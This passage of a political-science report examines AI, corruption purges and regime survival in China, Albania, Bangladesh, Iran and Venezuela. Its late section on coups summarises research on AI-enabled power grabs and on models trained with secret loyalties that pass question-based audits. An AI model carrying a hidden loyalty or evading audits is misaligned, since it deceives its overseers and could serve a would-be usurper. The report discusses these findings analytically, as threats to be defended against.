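Zero Trust was a small part of the campaign that Xi began in 2012, when he promised to pursue both senior officials ("tigers") and junior ones ("flies"). The party punished 889,000 people in 2024 and 983,000 in 2025 (Cao, 2026, *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*). The 2025 figure was the highest in two decades, according to UNN's *Xi Jinping intensifies purges in China* (2026).

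China's disciplinary bodies punished another 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. Dong and Sun (2026) report in *前三季度全国纪检监察机关处分68万人*, for the state news agency Xinhua, that about 467,000 of them were non-officials in villages, companies and elsewhere, and 105 held the rank of provincial leader or minister, or higher. The disciplinary bodies also received 847,000 accusations from the public in that period, so they still get much of their information from people.

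Few of those punished go to prison. According to ABC Color's *China sanciona a 680.000 personas en 9 meses* (2026), the courts handled corruption cases involving 40,000 people in 2025. That is about 4 per cent of the number the party punished that year. The party therefore has wide discretion over whether a corrupt official receives a warning or a trial.

Critics say Xi uses this discretion to remove rivals. In September 2026 the party announced the expulsion of two generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, for corruption and other offences. That left Xi and one general as the only members of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Other researchers think the campaign is largely genuine, because it has also changed the rules that gave officials opportunities to take bribes. Both views can be right, because if many officials are corrupt, a leader can remove his rivals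 without false charges by choosing whom to investigate.

### Does punishing officials win support?

Xi said in 2014 that the party had to fight corruption to win the people's support. Wang and Dickson (2021), in *How corruption investigations undermine regime support*, found that each additional investigation can reduce that support. They interviewed about 4,000 people in each of 2010 and 2014, in the same 49 Chinese cities and districts, and compared provinces where the party had investigated many officials with provinces where it had investigated few.

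Every 200 additional investigations in a province, about the provincial average, lowered support for the central party by 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, where the average score was about 8. Support fell only among people who had previously thought officials honest, and it fell more among those who followed political news on social media. People who already thought officials corrupt learned nothing new from the investigations. Wang and Dickson note that they measured the effect of more investigations compared with fewer, not the effect of having a campaign at all.

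Huhe and colleagues used telephone surveys in 36 large cities in 2011, 2012 and 2015. Trust in the central and local governments fell over the period, but people trusted the central government more in provinces where the party had investigated senior provincial officials. This could fit with Wang and Dickson's result, since people may take one governor's disgrace as a sign that Beijing is doing its job but conclude from hundreds of cases that the whole system is corrupt. But Huhe and colleagues also found that cases against lower officials raised trust, which is harder to reconcile with Wang and Dickson's result. Their finding on senior officials is also flawed, because their list includes men such as Zhou Benshun, the party secretary of Hebei, whose investigation began in July 2015, four months after the last survey.

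Experiments are more encouraging for the party. *What makes anticorruption popular?* found that Chinese people think better of local officials who punish corrupt subordinates, although MIT News notes that it is unclear whether such punishments reduce corruption. Kang and Zhu, in *Do People Trust the Government More?*, conclude that intensive campaigns are more likely to raise trust among ordinary people than among elites. Pan, Shu and Ye, in *Exploring the dynamics of corruption perceptions in sustained anti-corruption campaigns*, describe growing evidence that investigations make a government look more corrupt in the short run and less corrupt later.

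The effect on public opinion looks small and could be positive or negative. *Big Tigers, Big Data*, a study of online reactions, found that the anti-corruption campaign mostly increased support for individual leaders and might weaken the legal institutions that control corruption in the long run. That would help Xi more than it would help the party stay in power after him.

### Diella

Albania has also tried to use AI against corruption. Unlike China, it holds competitive elections, so its experience can show how AI works in administration but not whether AI keeps an autocracy in power.

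In September 2025 Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama named an AI system called Diella ("sun") minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services from private firms. Diella had started earlier that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government website for official documents. Rama promised that it would manage and award all public tenders and make them completely free of corruption. But the government gave no details of how people would supervise it or prevent manipulation, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*.

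MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* reports that the opposition Democratic Party called the appointment "unconstitutional", while Rama insisted that Diella was constitutional. The practical difficulty is accountability, because a human minister who awards a contract unfairly can resign or go to prison and a program cannot. A losing bidder therefore needs to know which person is responsible for the program's decision. The article also reports that officials never planned to leave procurement to Diella alone.

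A government agency built Diella, and critics quickly warned that politicians could control it. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* reports that, according to an international network of investigative journalists, the agency is under investigation for rigged tenders and for cooperating with a criminal group. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a plan to divert public funds. These allegations are against people and don't show that the program has rigged a contract.

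Diella has probably not had the chance to rig a tender, since government announcements suggest that it does not assess them yet. Economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj set autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. However, Respekt's *Ministryně bez těla a bez emocí* states that Diella already assesses tenders.

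On 17 November 2026 Rama presented a new centralised system with its own administrative staff (Kokonozi 2026, *Rama*). AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella will keep a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to gather papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, to work on a range of procurement processes. He said that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning", according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. Fourteen months after Rama promised an AI minister that would award every contract, the government was describing a role closer to administrative support.

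Officials could still rig contracts even if a program judged every bid fairly. An official who wants a certain firm to win can write the tender so that only that firm qualifies, for example by requiring ten years' experience of building a particular kind of bridge. The program would then correctly choose the only eligible bidder. To prevent this, the program would also have to decide what the state needs to buy, which few ministers would accept.

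### Who decides where the system looks

In both countries, politicians decide what the system may examine. Zero Trust searched the accounts of county officials in Hunan but not those of the most powerful bureaucrats. A leader could just as easily aim such a system at a rival's friends. Jailing a corrupt friend would look to the public like ordinary law enforcement, but it would also warn the rest of the elite.

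The system also gives power to the people who operate it, since anyone who can search every official's bank records can search those of the ruler's family. Zhou Yongkang, who once ran China's security apparatus, was among the most senior men the campaign brought down. In 2025 the disciplinary bodies also opened cases against 4,119 of their own staff, as Yang Zekun (2026) reported in China Daily.

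Whether using AI against corruption lengthens a regime's life depends partly on whether loyalty still protects officials from prosecution. Suppose a minister values his post at 100 and a prison sentence at −100. A successful plot against the ruler would be worth 150 to him, and a failed one would send him to prison. If plots succeed 30 per cent of the time, plotting is worth 0.3 × 150 − 0.7 × 100 = −25 on average. Staying loyal is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p*, where *p* is the risk that the ruler prosecutes him anyway. He does better by staying loyal as long as *p* is below 62.5 per cent.

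The table shows how this limit changes if AI makes plots easier to detect or ends the graft that made the post worth having. The numbers are invented, so only the differences between the rows matter.

| Graft | Value of the post | Chance that a plot succeeds | Risk of prosecution at which plotting becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated | 100 | 30% | 63% |
| Tolerated | 100 | 10% | 88% |
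| Ended | 40 | 10% | 82% |
| Ended | 40 | 30% | 46% |

A ruler is safest if he uses AI to watch for plots and lets loyal ministers keep stealing. He is in most danger if he takes away that income without getting better at detecting plots. A system like Zero Trust could do this because it tracks money and property, although its maps of who knows whom might also reveal an alliance. A ruler who replaces bribes with high legal salaries keeps ministers' posts valuable but loses much of his hold over them, since he has less to charge them with.

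Purges raise *p* for everyone who remains. Observers had long regarded General Zhang Youxia as an ally of Xi, so other officers may have concluded from his expulsion that loyalty offers little protection. The party has nonetheless kept firm control, perhaps because its surveillance of the elite makes a plot look hopeless. Still, officials do not seem to have become obedient. In a speech published in October 2026, after almost 14 years of the campaign, Xi complained that some of his directives were still ignored or carried out wrongly, ABC Color reports.

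Even a successful plot might change only the leader, as Sadat's assassination did in Egypt, and the new leader would inherit the files. The regime is in more danger if the elite splits and each side publishes what it knows about the other. Going by Wang and Dickson's evidence, this would do the most damage among people who still believed in their officials.

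## Bangladesh, Iran and Venezuela: three regimes under attack

A ruler who knows which officials steal and which citizens plan to protest still needs someone to arrest them. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, Lian (2026) argues that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but that they still rely on police, soldiers and officials who can shirk, disobey or defect.

The Journal of Democracy's *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) disputes that this problem will last, arguing that autocrats will use AI to root out officials who work slowly, leak documents or refuse to cooperate. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, on the blog hegemon, makes a similar point. It gives the example of software that notices when a local official starts to spend more money or keeps different appointments, so the ruler no longer has to trust informers with their own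 motives.

The disagreement depends on what kind of disobedience a ruler faces. If a policeman gets an alert about his neighbour and reports that nobody was at home, software can catch him by checking where his phone was that evening. If a general tells the president that his troops will not fire on a crowd, there is nothing for software to detect, and the president needs other armed men to punish him.

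Between 2024 and 2026, three governments that had invested heavily in surveillance faced this kind of test.

### Bangladesh: the army declines to fire

Sheikh Hasina and her party, the Awami League, had governed Bangladesh since January 2009. The main opposition party boycotted the January 2024 election after police jailed thousands of its members. Under the rule that Geddes and colleagues use, her government would probably count as an autocracy that began as an elected government.

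Sheikh Hasina's government had bought a lot of equipment for finding its opponents. A state agency, the National Telecommunication Monitoring Centre, could intercept calls and internet traffic. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in January 2023 that the government had paid about $5.7 million for a van that could intercept nearby phones. Tech Global Institute, a research group, estimated that Bangladesh spent nearly $190 million on surveillance technology between 2015 and 2025. Most of this equipment intercepts messages and does not analyse them with AI, so Bangladesh is better evidence about the last-mile problem than about AI itself.

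The protests began over government jobs. In June 2024 a court restored a rule that reserved 30 per cent of them for descendants of people who had fought in Bangladesh's 1971 war of independence, and other quotas brought the reserved share to 56 per cent. Hundreds of thousands of graduates competed for a few thousand civil service posts each year, and many students saw the rule as a way to give jobs to the ruling party's supporters. In Gerschewski's terms, the quota co-opted one group while disadvantaging a much larger one.

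Corruption made the grievance worse. To show that she was acting against it, Hasina told a press conference on 14 July that a former servant in her house was now worth 4 billion taka, about $34 million, and travelled by helicopter. At the same event she compared the protesters to the descendants of wartime collaborators, which brought far more students onto the streets that night. Feldstein and Joshi describe the movement as young people with smartphones and social media accounts mobilising outrage against nepotism and self-dealing.

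A committee appointed by the next government later estimated that $234 billion had left Bangladesh illegally under Hasina, or about $16 billion a year. The committee had a motive to blame the previous government, and the true figure is very hard to establish. But the students did not need an estimate to see corruption, since they could compare their own job prospects with those of Hasina's former servant.

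The government tried several ways of stopping the protests:

- On 18 July it cut off the internet across the country. Broadband came back after five days and mobile data after ten.
- It imposed a curfew on the night of 19 July and sent in the army.
- Two days later the Supreme Court reduced the reserved share of jobs to 7 per cent, which met most of the original demand.
- In late July detectives held six of the movement's coordinators and released a video in which they called off the protests. Other coordinators said the police had forced them to make it.

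The police were able to find the leaders and detain them, but this did not stop the protests, for the same reason that the Stasi's work against dissident groups failed in Leipzig. By then people were angry about the killings and would march without anyone in particular telling them to. The concession on jobs failed too, because it came after the police had killed well over a hundred people. On 3 August the movement reduced its demands to one, that Hasina resign.

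About 90 people died on 4 August alone. According to Reuters, which cited two serving officers, the army chief, General Waker-uz-Zaman, met his generals that night and decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce the curfew. He then told Hasina's office that his soldiers could not carry out the lockdown she wanted. The next day large crowds marched into the capital, Dhaka, and she fled to India by helicopter. The UN human rights office estimated in February 2025 that as many as 1,400 people had died between 1 July and 15 August, most of them shot by the security forces.

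The police and paramilitary units obeyed to the end, but the army did not. Hasina had appointed Zaman, a relative by marriage, as army chief only six weeks earlier, but this did not secure his loyalty. The army also had a lot to lose abroad, since Bangladesh is one of the largest contributors of troops to UN peacekeeping, which pays soldiers well. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in 2025 that his office had warned the army that it might lose this role if it took part in the repression. We can't tell how much the warning mattered, since Türk had an interest in showing that his office had influence.

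On 4 August, Hasina had too few armed men willing to stop the march on Dhaka. Better surveillance software might have identified most of the marchers, but it would not have solved that problem.

### Iran: enforcing a dress code by camera

Iran's rulers had tried to rely less on people to police the streets. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over how she wore her headscarf. Protests spread across the country under the slogan "Women, Life, Freedom", and security forces killed more than 500 protesters, according to the Stimson Center, an American research institute. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the government used facial recognition, location data and analysis of web traffic against the movement from its early days.

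The regime then changed how it enforced the dress code. *The Hijab Law and Smart Repression of Iranians*, by PRISM, a project that studies surveillance in Iran, says this was because street patrols had lost legitimacy after Amini's death and the authorities could now identify people by face, SIM card, identity card and licence plate. Women in cities such as Isfahan and Rasht began to receive threatening text messages about their dress. PRISM's *Iran's Hybrid Surveillance Model* argues that the system's real strength is in connecting phone tracking with identity cards and public transport data, although facial recognition gets the headlines.

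Much of Iran's equipment came from abroad. Global Voices cites a February 2026 study by the organisation Article 19, which found that Iran relied heavily on Chinese technology to control the internet. Chinese firms also supplied facial recognition, and Iran acquired FindFace, a Russian face recognition program.

Iran's enforcement of veiling through cars shows how much a government can reduce face-to-face policing. When a camera or a plain-clothes agent with a police app records the licence plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman, the police can order the owner to give up the car. No officer has to drag her into a van in front of a crowd, as the patrol did with Amini. Amnesty International, quoted by the American radio station KPNW, found that the police had ordered the confiscation of hundreds of thousands of vehicles between April 2023 and March 2024.

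This made enforcement easier but did not restore obedience. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that even before 2026 women kept appearing in public without headscarves. Kuran's model may explain why this defiance is hard to contain. Most people hide their political opinions, but everyone on the street can see an uncovered head, and each woman who goes out uncovered makes it easier for the next one. Recording her on camera or frightening her with a text message does not prevent passers-by from seeing her.

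The government was also divided over the policy. The Stimson Center reports that parliament passed a harsh new headscarf bill and President Masoud Pezeshkian refused to enforce it. This is the last-mile problem with the president as the unwilling official.

Iran also got better at shutting down communications. Its domestic network, the National Information Network, can keep running when the authorities cut the connection to the global internet. *From Coercion to Code*, an article in Middle East Quarterly, cites the extended nationwide shutdowns of 2025 and 2026 as evidence of the regime's growing ability to control digital connections. A government with such a network can keep banks and offices open during a blackout, so it can sustain a longer one. Bangladesh had no equivalent, and its shutdown stopped mobile payments and cut garment factories off from their foreign customers.

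### Uprising and war in 2026

In the last days of 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops over the collapse of the currency. The protest grew into what Anastasopoulos and Lian describe as the largest since 1979, with millions of people on the streets in all 31 provinces. In their account, the regime survived through extreme violence rather than technology, using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias. They write that more than thirty thousand people may have died.

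That figure is very uncertain, and the Iranian authorities acknowledged only about 3,100 deaths. Relative to population, even the official number is about four times the death toll in Bangladesh.

Their judgement about technology is convincing on the deterrence of protest, since millions of people came out despite years of cameras and text messages. It is less certain for what happened next. The shutdown may have stopped protesters in one city from learning how many were still marching in another, and facial recognition may have helped the police find people afterwards. These effects would be hard to separate from the effect of the shooting, because they all happened within a few weeks.

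On 28 February 2026 American and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989. The Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 clerics, chose his son Mojtaba to succeed him on 8 March. CNN's *Iran names slain supreme leader's son as successor* (2026) reports that the president, parliament and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps then pledged allegiance in turn, during a near-total communications blackout. The Guards are a military force, separate from the regular army, whose task is to protect the regime.

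Mojtaba was a weak candidate by the regime's own standards. A revolution against a hereditary monarchy had created the office, and his father had held it before him. He had also never reached the clerical rank that many loyalists think the office requires. State media had so little footage of him that they filled the gaps with AI-generated video.

Iran's new supreme leader has since remained out of sight. In *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, Hafezi and McDowall (2026) report that he missed his father's main funeral ceremonies in July and did not even send a written message. Iranian officials say security concerns keep him away, while other reports say the February strikes seriously injured him. AI can produce images of a leader, but it does not seem to have convinced people that he is in charge.

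As of late November 2026, the regime still stands. In a written message on 26 November, Mojtaba called on the Basij, the Guards' volunteer force, to expand its reach in society, according to ABP Live's *Who Controls Iran After Khamenei?* (2026). Pezeshkian has complained of difficulty communicating with Mojtaba, and there are reports of friction between the government and the Guards.

It is less clear who governs Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) reported in July that a group of military, clerical and civilian figures had made the decisions since Khamenei's death. A Journal of Democracy summary published the same summer went further and called the Guards "the regime itself".

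If the Guards now choose the leader and the clerics only confirm the choice, the informal rules have changed, which can end a regime. But the Guards were already at the centre of the ruling group before the war, and the clerics, the president and parliament all keep their offices. Most researchers would probably record one regime that has lasted since 1979, just as they record a single regime in Egypt before and after Sadat's assassination. Djuve and colleagues, who count smaller changes in the rules, might well record a new regime in 2026.

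### Why the Guards stayed loyal

The governments of Bangladesh and Iran could both identify the protesters, and both cut off the internet and shot people. The two cases differed in whether each country's strongest armed force would keep killing.

A commander who receives an order to fire has to guess whether the regime will survive. Suppose that if he obeys and it survives, he keeps a career worth 50 to him, and that if he obeys and it falls, he faces trial, which is worth −100. If he refuses and it survives, he loses his post, at −50. If he refuses and it falls, the new government is grateful, which is worth 20. If *q* is the probability that the regime survives, he obeys when

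50*q* − 100(1 − *q*) > −50*q* + 20(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 55 per cent.

If AI makes disobedience easier to detect, and the punishment for refusing rises from −50 to −100, he obeys when *q* is above 44 per cent. Believers in AI monitoring expect this effect, and it could matter in a close contest.

Changing what happens to the commander if the regime falls matters far more. If its fall would leave him at −100 whether or not he had obeyed, and the punishment for refusing is the original one, he does better by obeying as long as the regime has any chance of surviving. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why commanders with no future under another government are so valuable to a ruler.

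The Bangladeshi army was close to the first case. It was older than Hasina's government and expected to outlast it, and Zaman kept his post when she fled. Geddes similarly argues that military regimes are short-lived because officers can usually return to the barracks. The Guards are closer to the last case. Clerics created them to defend the revolution, and according to CNN, economic networks linked to them prop up the system. A new government would have strong reasons to take away their businesses, and many of their officers could expect trials.

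The foreign militias fit this explanation too. A fighter from Iraq or Afghanistan is less likely to have relatives in the crowd, and he can leave the country afterwards. A ruler who brings in foreigners deals with the last-mile problem by replacing the people who carry out orders, and some writers expect machines to replace them more completely.

Past violence can also make forces more loyal. After Hasina fell, a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in her absence and sent her former police chief to prison, even though he had testified against her. Commanders elsewhere may conclude that they should refuse early. But those who have already ordered their men to shoot will see that refusing now might not save them, so each massacre can leave a regime with a smaller but more dependable force.

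Explaining a regime's survival by the loyalty of its forces can be as circular as explaining collapse by lost legitimacy, if the only evidence of loyalty is that its forces fired. The argument is stronger here because some of the differences were already visible in 2023, when the Guards had their own businesses and ideology and Bangladesh's army earned money and prestige from the United Nations. Still, few observers predicted that Zaman would refuse, and Bangladesh's police also faced trials but obeyed until the last day.

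The probability *q* also depends on what other commanders do. If one general refuses, the regime's chances fall, and the next general has more reason to refuse. Security forces can therefore collapse as suddenly as Kuran's crowds can form, and a poll of officers a week earlier could show no sign of it. The district police chief in Leipzig in 1989 was at a point where such a collapse could begin when he asked for permission to hold back.

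### Venezuela: surveillance built in layers

The American attack on Venezuela's regime was aimed at one man, President Nicolás Maduro. American forces captured him in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and his surveillance system is still running.

The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) published the main study of that system in September 2026. Global Voices' *Warning Signals* (2026) summarises the six layers ASPI identified: telecommunications, digital identity, central databases, video surveillance, internet control, and now analytics and AI. Chinese companies such as Huawei, ZTE and Hikvision helped build them over two decades under separate contracts.

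The most important layer for ordinary people is the Homeland Card, a digital identity card that gives access to social benefits. It had 21.8 million registered users in January 2023, about three quarters of the population, and served up to 14.2 million people a month. A code on each card links its holder to a state database. The card therefore serves two of Gerschewski's three means, because benefit payments can win people over and the records of those payments help the police.

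The card also lets an official cut off someone's food subsidy as punishment by changing a database entry, without sending police. But this works only while the government has benefits to withhold. Venezuela's economy shrank by roughly three quarters between 2013 and 2021, which made people more dependent on state food but left the state with much less to give them.

An earlier study by the Venezuelan group VE Sin Filtro and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab put the cost of the whole apparatus at more than $1 billion. Infobae's *El gran ojo del régimen* (2026) reports some of its findings:

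- Officials can combine images from the VEN911 street cameras with records from the benefits system, the intelligence service and telephone interception.
- Telefónica, a Spanish phone company, recorded 1,523,363 intercepted mobile lines in Venezuela in 2021. That is about one line for every 18 inhabitants, from a single operator.
- The government used an app called VenApp to encourage people to report critics.
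- The internet domain of the benefits system belongs to the ruling party and not to any state body.

After the July 2024 election, which Maduro almost certainly lost, this apparatus helped him stay in power. TechRadar's *US inherits Venezuelan surveillance state built on banned Chinese tech and AI* describes how the authorities identified protesters online and followed them with video and drones. Many protest leaders disappeared. The arrests depended on the security forces, who carried them out.

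AI has played little part so far. In January 2025 Maduro announced a national command room and 5,334 local data rooms to supply it, and said it would run on Chinese technology and AI. In July 2025 his government signed a memorandum with iFlytek, a Chinese company that specialises in speech recognition. The United States has restricted trade with iFlytek since 2019 because of its role in the repression in Xinjiang. The company sells a service that picks out one voice among thousands, and software that it says can detect more than 100 types of politically sensitive content in voice messages.

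*Maduro Is Gone, but His Surveillance State Has a Chinese AI Upgrade*, by ASPI researchers in Homeland Security Newswire, says that nobody has yet built the AI layer and that there is no public evidence of iFlytek or any other Chinese company operating such a system in Venezuela. The terms of the memorandum are mostly secret. *Un informe advierte de los riesgos de implementar la IA china*, in 14ymedio, adds that nobody has shown that the existing systems are fully integrated. The ASPI report's claims about AI are therefore a warning about what could happen. ASPI received funding for the report from the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against dictatorships, and the report ends with recommendations to Washington, so it is likely to stress the danger.

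### Did the Venezuelan regime end?

Two days after Maduro's capture, his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. As of September 2026 she still held the post, with American support.

There is a strong case that the same regime is still in power. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) reports that Rodríguez had supervised the intelligence service, SEBIN, and had negotiated the iFlytek agreement herself. According to 14ymedio, she has not announced that she will cancel it. ASPI and the UN's fact-finding mission both found that the new government had neither liberalised nor dismantled the surveillance system. The movement that Hugo Chávez led to power after the 1998 election still governs, and no free election has taken place.

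The case against this is that the rules for choosing the leader have changed. In Homeland Security Newswire, the researchers quote President Trump saying that the United States was "in charge" and that Rodríguez "really doesn't have a choice". If the US government can decide who governs Venezuela, part of the group that holds power is now abroad.

When American troops removed Panama's dictator, General Manuel Noriega, in 1989, his regime ended too. Guillermo Endara, the opposition candidate who had won that year's annulled election, became president, and the army that had kept Noriega in power was disbanded soon afterwards. In Venezuela the Americans removed only the president, and his deputy took over the party, the intelligence service and the files.

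By this report's definition, the regime has therefore probably survived, but it has lost much of its independence. A foreign power can now decide whether it lasts, as was true of East Germany's regime. If Washington insists on a free election and the ruling party loses, the regime will have ended by election, even though a military raid started the process.

The VE Sin Filtro study concluded that surveillance technology and institutions can outlast the leader who built them. This seems right, and it can help a regime survive the sudden loss of its leader. A successor normally needs time to learn who is loyal and who is dangerous, but one who takes over working databases and an intelligence service she used to supervise can start from what her predecessor knew. This may have helped Rodríguez, though her agreement with Washington probably mattered more.

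### The three compared

| | Bangladesh, 2024 | Iran, 2026 | Venezuela, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Mass protest | Mass protest, then air strikes that killed the leader | Foreign raid that captured the leader |
| Security forces | Police obeyed, army refused to fire | Guards obeyed and foreign militias helped | Stayed in place under the vice president |
| Economy | Growing by about 4 per cent, inflation near 12 per cent | Collapsing currency | Small fraction of its size in 2013 |
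| Surveillance | Interception equipment | Face recognition, phone tracking, domestic internet | Benefit card, cameras, interception |
| Outcome | Ruling group lost power | Regime standing in November 2026 | Ruling party in office in September 2026 |

Economic conditions do not explain why one regime fell and the other two survived. Bangladesh's regime fell although its economy was the healthiest of the three, while Venezuela's survived a far worse contraction than the 4 per cent that typically preceded the fall of a single-party regime in Geddes's data. Economic trouble seems to explain why people protested in Bangladesh and Iran better than it explains whether they won. Nearly eight million people have left Venezuela, many of them because they were hungry. Emigration helped to bring down the East German regime, but in Venezuela it probably removed more opponents than it inspired.

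Surveillance does not clearly explain the different outcomes either. Iran had the most advanced system and faced the largest uprising. The loyalty of the security forces fits the outcomes best, but three cases are too few to establish a cause. Bangladesh also differs from the other two in many ways. Its army is a national institution with its own income from abroad, its press was freer, and its government had no foreign militias to call on.

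Whether a regime survives also depends on the kind of attack. Air strikes and raids can remove a leader, but they leave most of the people who carry out the orders in place. Iraq's regime ended in 2003 because a foreign army occupied the capital and dissolved the ruling party and the armed forces. A regime can survive the loss of its leader if it can name a successor within days. Iran did so in about a week and Venezuela in two days, and both regimes survived. Using AI to watch citizens does not protect a regime from such attacks.

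None of the three regimes has lasted so long that it needs a special explanation. At the average collapse risk since 2001, 3.7 per cent a year, about 57 of 100 regimes would last 15 years, as Hasina's did. About 36 would last 27 years, like Venezuela's, and 17 would last 47 years, like Iran's. The Iranian and Venezuelan regimes had also built most of what kept them in power, including Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Venezuelan ruling party's network of clients, before they bought any AI.

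Iran also shows that a ruler can become dependent on the force that protects his regime. Mojtaba Khamenei owes his position largely to the Guards, so he cannot easily refuse them money, ministries or a say in who succeeds him. If they decide that they no longer need a cleric at the top, they could end the regime that began in 1979.

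## A regime whose police, army and offices are automated

Mojtaba Khamenei cannot easily refuse the Revolutionary Guards money or ministries, because nobody else in Iran can do what they do for him. A ruler whose police, soldiers and clerks were machines would not depend on anyone in that way. No such regime exists, so the case that one would last very long rests on reasoning about people who refuse orders and people whose work pays for the state.

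### Why refusal has limited rulers

A dictator needs thousands of people to clear squares, read mail and guard borders. Some of them may refuse an order because they have relatives among the protesters, because it goes further than they are willing to go, or because they care how the next government will treat them. A ruler who expects this has to pay them well and avoid orders that would split them. If machines did the work, he would lose these reasons for restraint, and he could stay in power even if nearly everyone wanted him gone.

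Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, brought this argument to a wide audience in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). In the passage that Truex quotes, Amodei writes that autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that "humans often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". He imagines millions of armed drones that could follow every citizen, and software that works out from people's conversations who disagrees with the government, even if they have never said so. In his view, citizens could defend themselves only with AI of comparable strength, which a repressed population would not have.

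The Decoder reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun and David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, have accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation, which Amodei denies. He has a commercial interest in some of what he recommends, since a ban on selling advanced chips to China would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the argument is simple enough to judge without trusting him.

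The second step of this argument is the weakest, because people refuse orders less often than it implies. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, and people carried out those killings. Iran's Revolutionary Guards fired on the crowds in 2026. Replacing forces like these with machines would gain a ruler little extra obedience, though it might free him from depending on his commanders. Machines would help most where soldiers are likely to refuse orders, as Bangladesh's army did.

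Most disobedience is also quieter than a general's refusal. A policeman warns his neighbour, or a clerk loses a file. Roberts, in Truex's interview, accepts that AI may help rulers with this problem, because they could get information from a machine instead of from agents with their own interests. She doubts that this settles the contest over information, since activists can use the same technology and people change their habits as they learn what the government monitors. Pan adds that AI produces a flood of new text, which could make a censor's job harder. These points apply to the current contest, but they would be less reassuring if the government also had weapons that needed no soldiers, because wording a message to evade censors does not protect people from armed drones.

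### Partial automation may be enough

People could stop being a check on the regime long before machines replace the last soldier. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of equal strength and needs 60 of them to hold the capital against a crowd.

| Units that are machines | Units that are people | Human units that must refuse to stop him | Share of human units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 41 | 41% |
| 30 | 70 | 41 | 59% |
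| 50 | 50 | 41 | 82% |
| 60 | 40 | Not possible | n/a |

With 60 machine units, the ruler no longer needs any of his soldiers, although 40 per cent of his force is still human. This assumes that units that refuse orders stay in their barracks. If they fought alongside the crowd, he would need more machines.

Automation should also make the remaining officers more likely to obey. A commander who knows that the automated half of the force will fire whatever he does will think the regime more likely to survive.

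Automating an army is risky because officers can see that the machines will weaken them while they still have the guns. Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana built up a presidential guard alongside the regular army, and resentment of it was among the reasons officers gave for overthrowing him in 1966. A general who expects to lose his power to refuse orders within five years has a reason to use it now. Rulers with unreliable officers would gain most from an automated army, but they would also run the greatest risk in building one. They might reduce that risk by starting with border posts and police drones, or by promising the generals control of the new machines.

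### Coups that need very few people

The same technology could bring regimes down. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could seize power without the many collaborators that coups have required in the past. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A few people at an AI company or in a government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons. Someone with access to a system's training could also give it a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner but later acts for someone else.

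A secretly loyal system that helped write the next generation of software could pass on its loyalty, and that software might later run an army. Davidson and co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so a plotter would not need to control every machine.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can already train small-scale secret loyalties into openly released models, and that these models pass audits that rely only on questioning them. It also describes a deployed model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. Both findings are far short of an automated army secretly loyal to one person. The paper calls the problem tractable because a secret loyalty must favour a particular person, which gives auditors something to look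 for.

Automating the police and army can help an autocrat stay in power, but it can also make a coup easier. Between 2001 and 2017 coups brought down only about one autocratic regime every four years, and one reason a coup is hard is that plotters must recruit others who may betray them. A plotter who needed only a hidden instruction in the drones' software would not have to recruit anyone. The ruler could order audits, but he would then have to let more people examine the system he depends on.

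### A state that does not need its people's work

Governments also have reason to care about ordinary people because they need them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and that this reliance has pushed them to provide schools and political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic rulers invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. They think the need for citizens' cooperation may influence governments even more than voting does. Few people notice this influence because every state so far has depended on its citizens.

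Workers in the United States have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, that share would shrink, and governments would have to raise their money elsewhere. *The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this situation to the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to do worse for their citizens than countries with more diverse economies. A government that relied on taxes from a few AI companies would not collect more revenue when its people were healthier and more skilled, as a government that relies on taxing wages does.

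Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If ordinary countries come to depend on AI for revenue as oil states depend on oil, Drago and Laine would take that as a sign of the curse.

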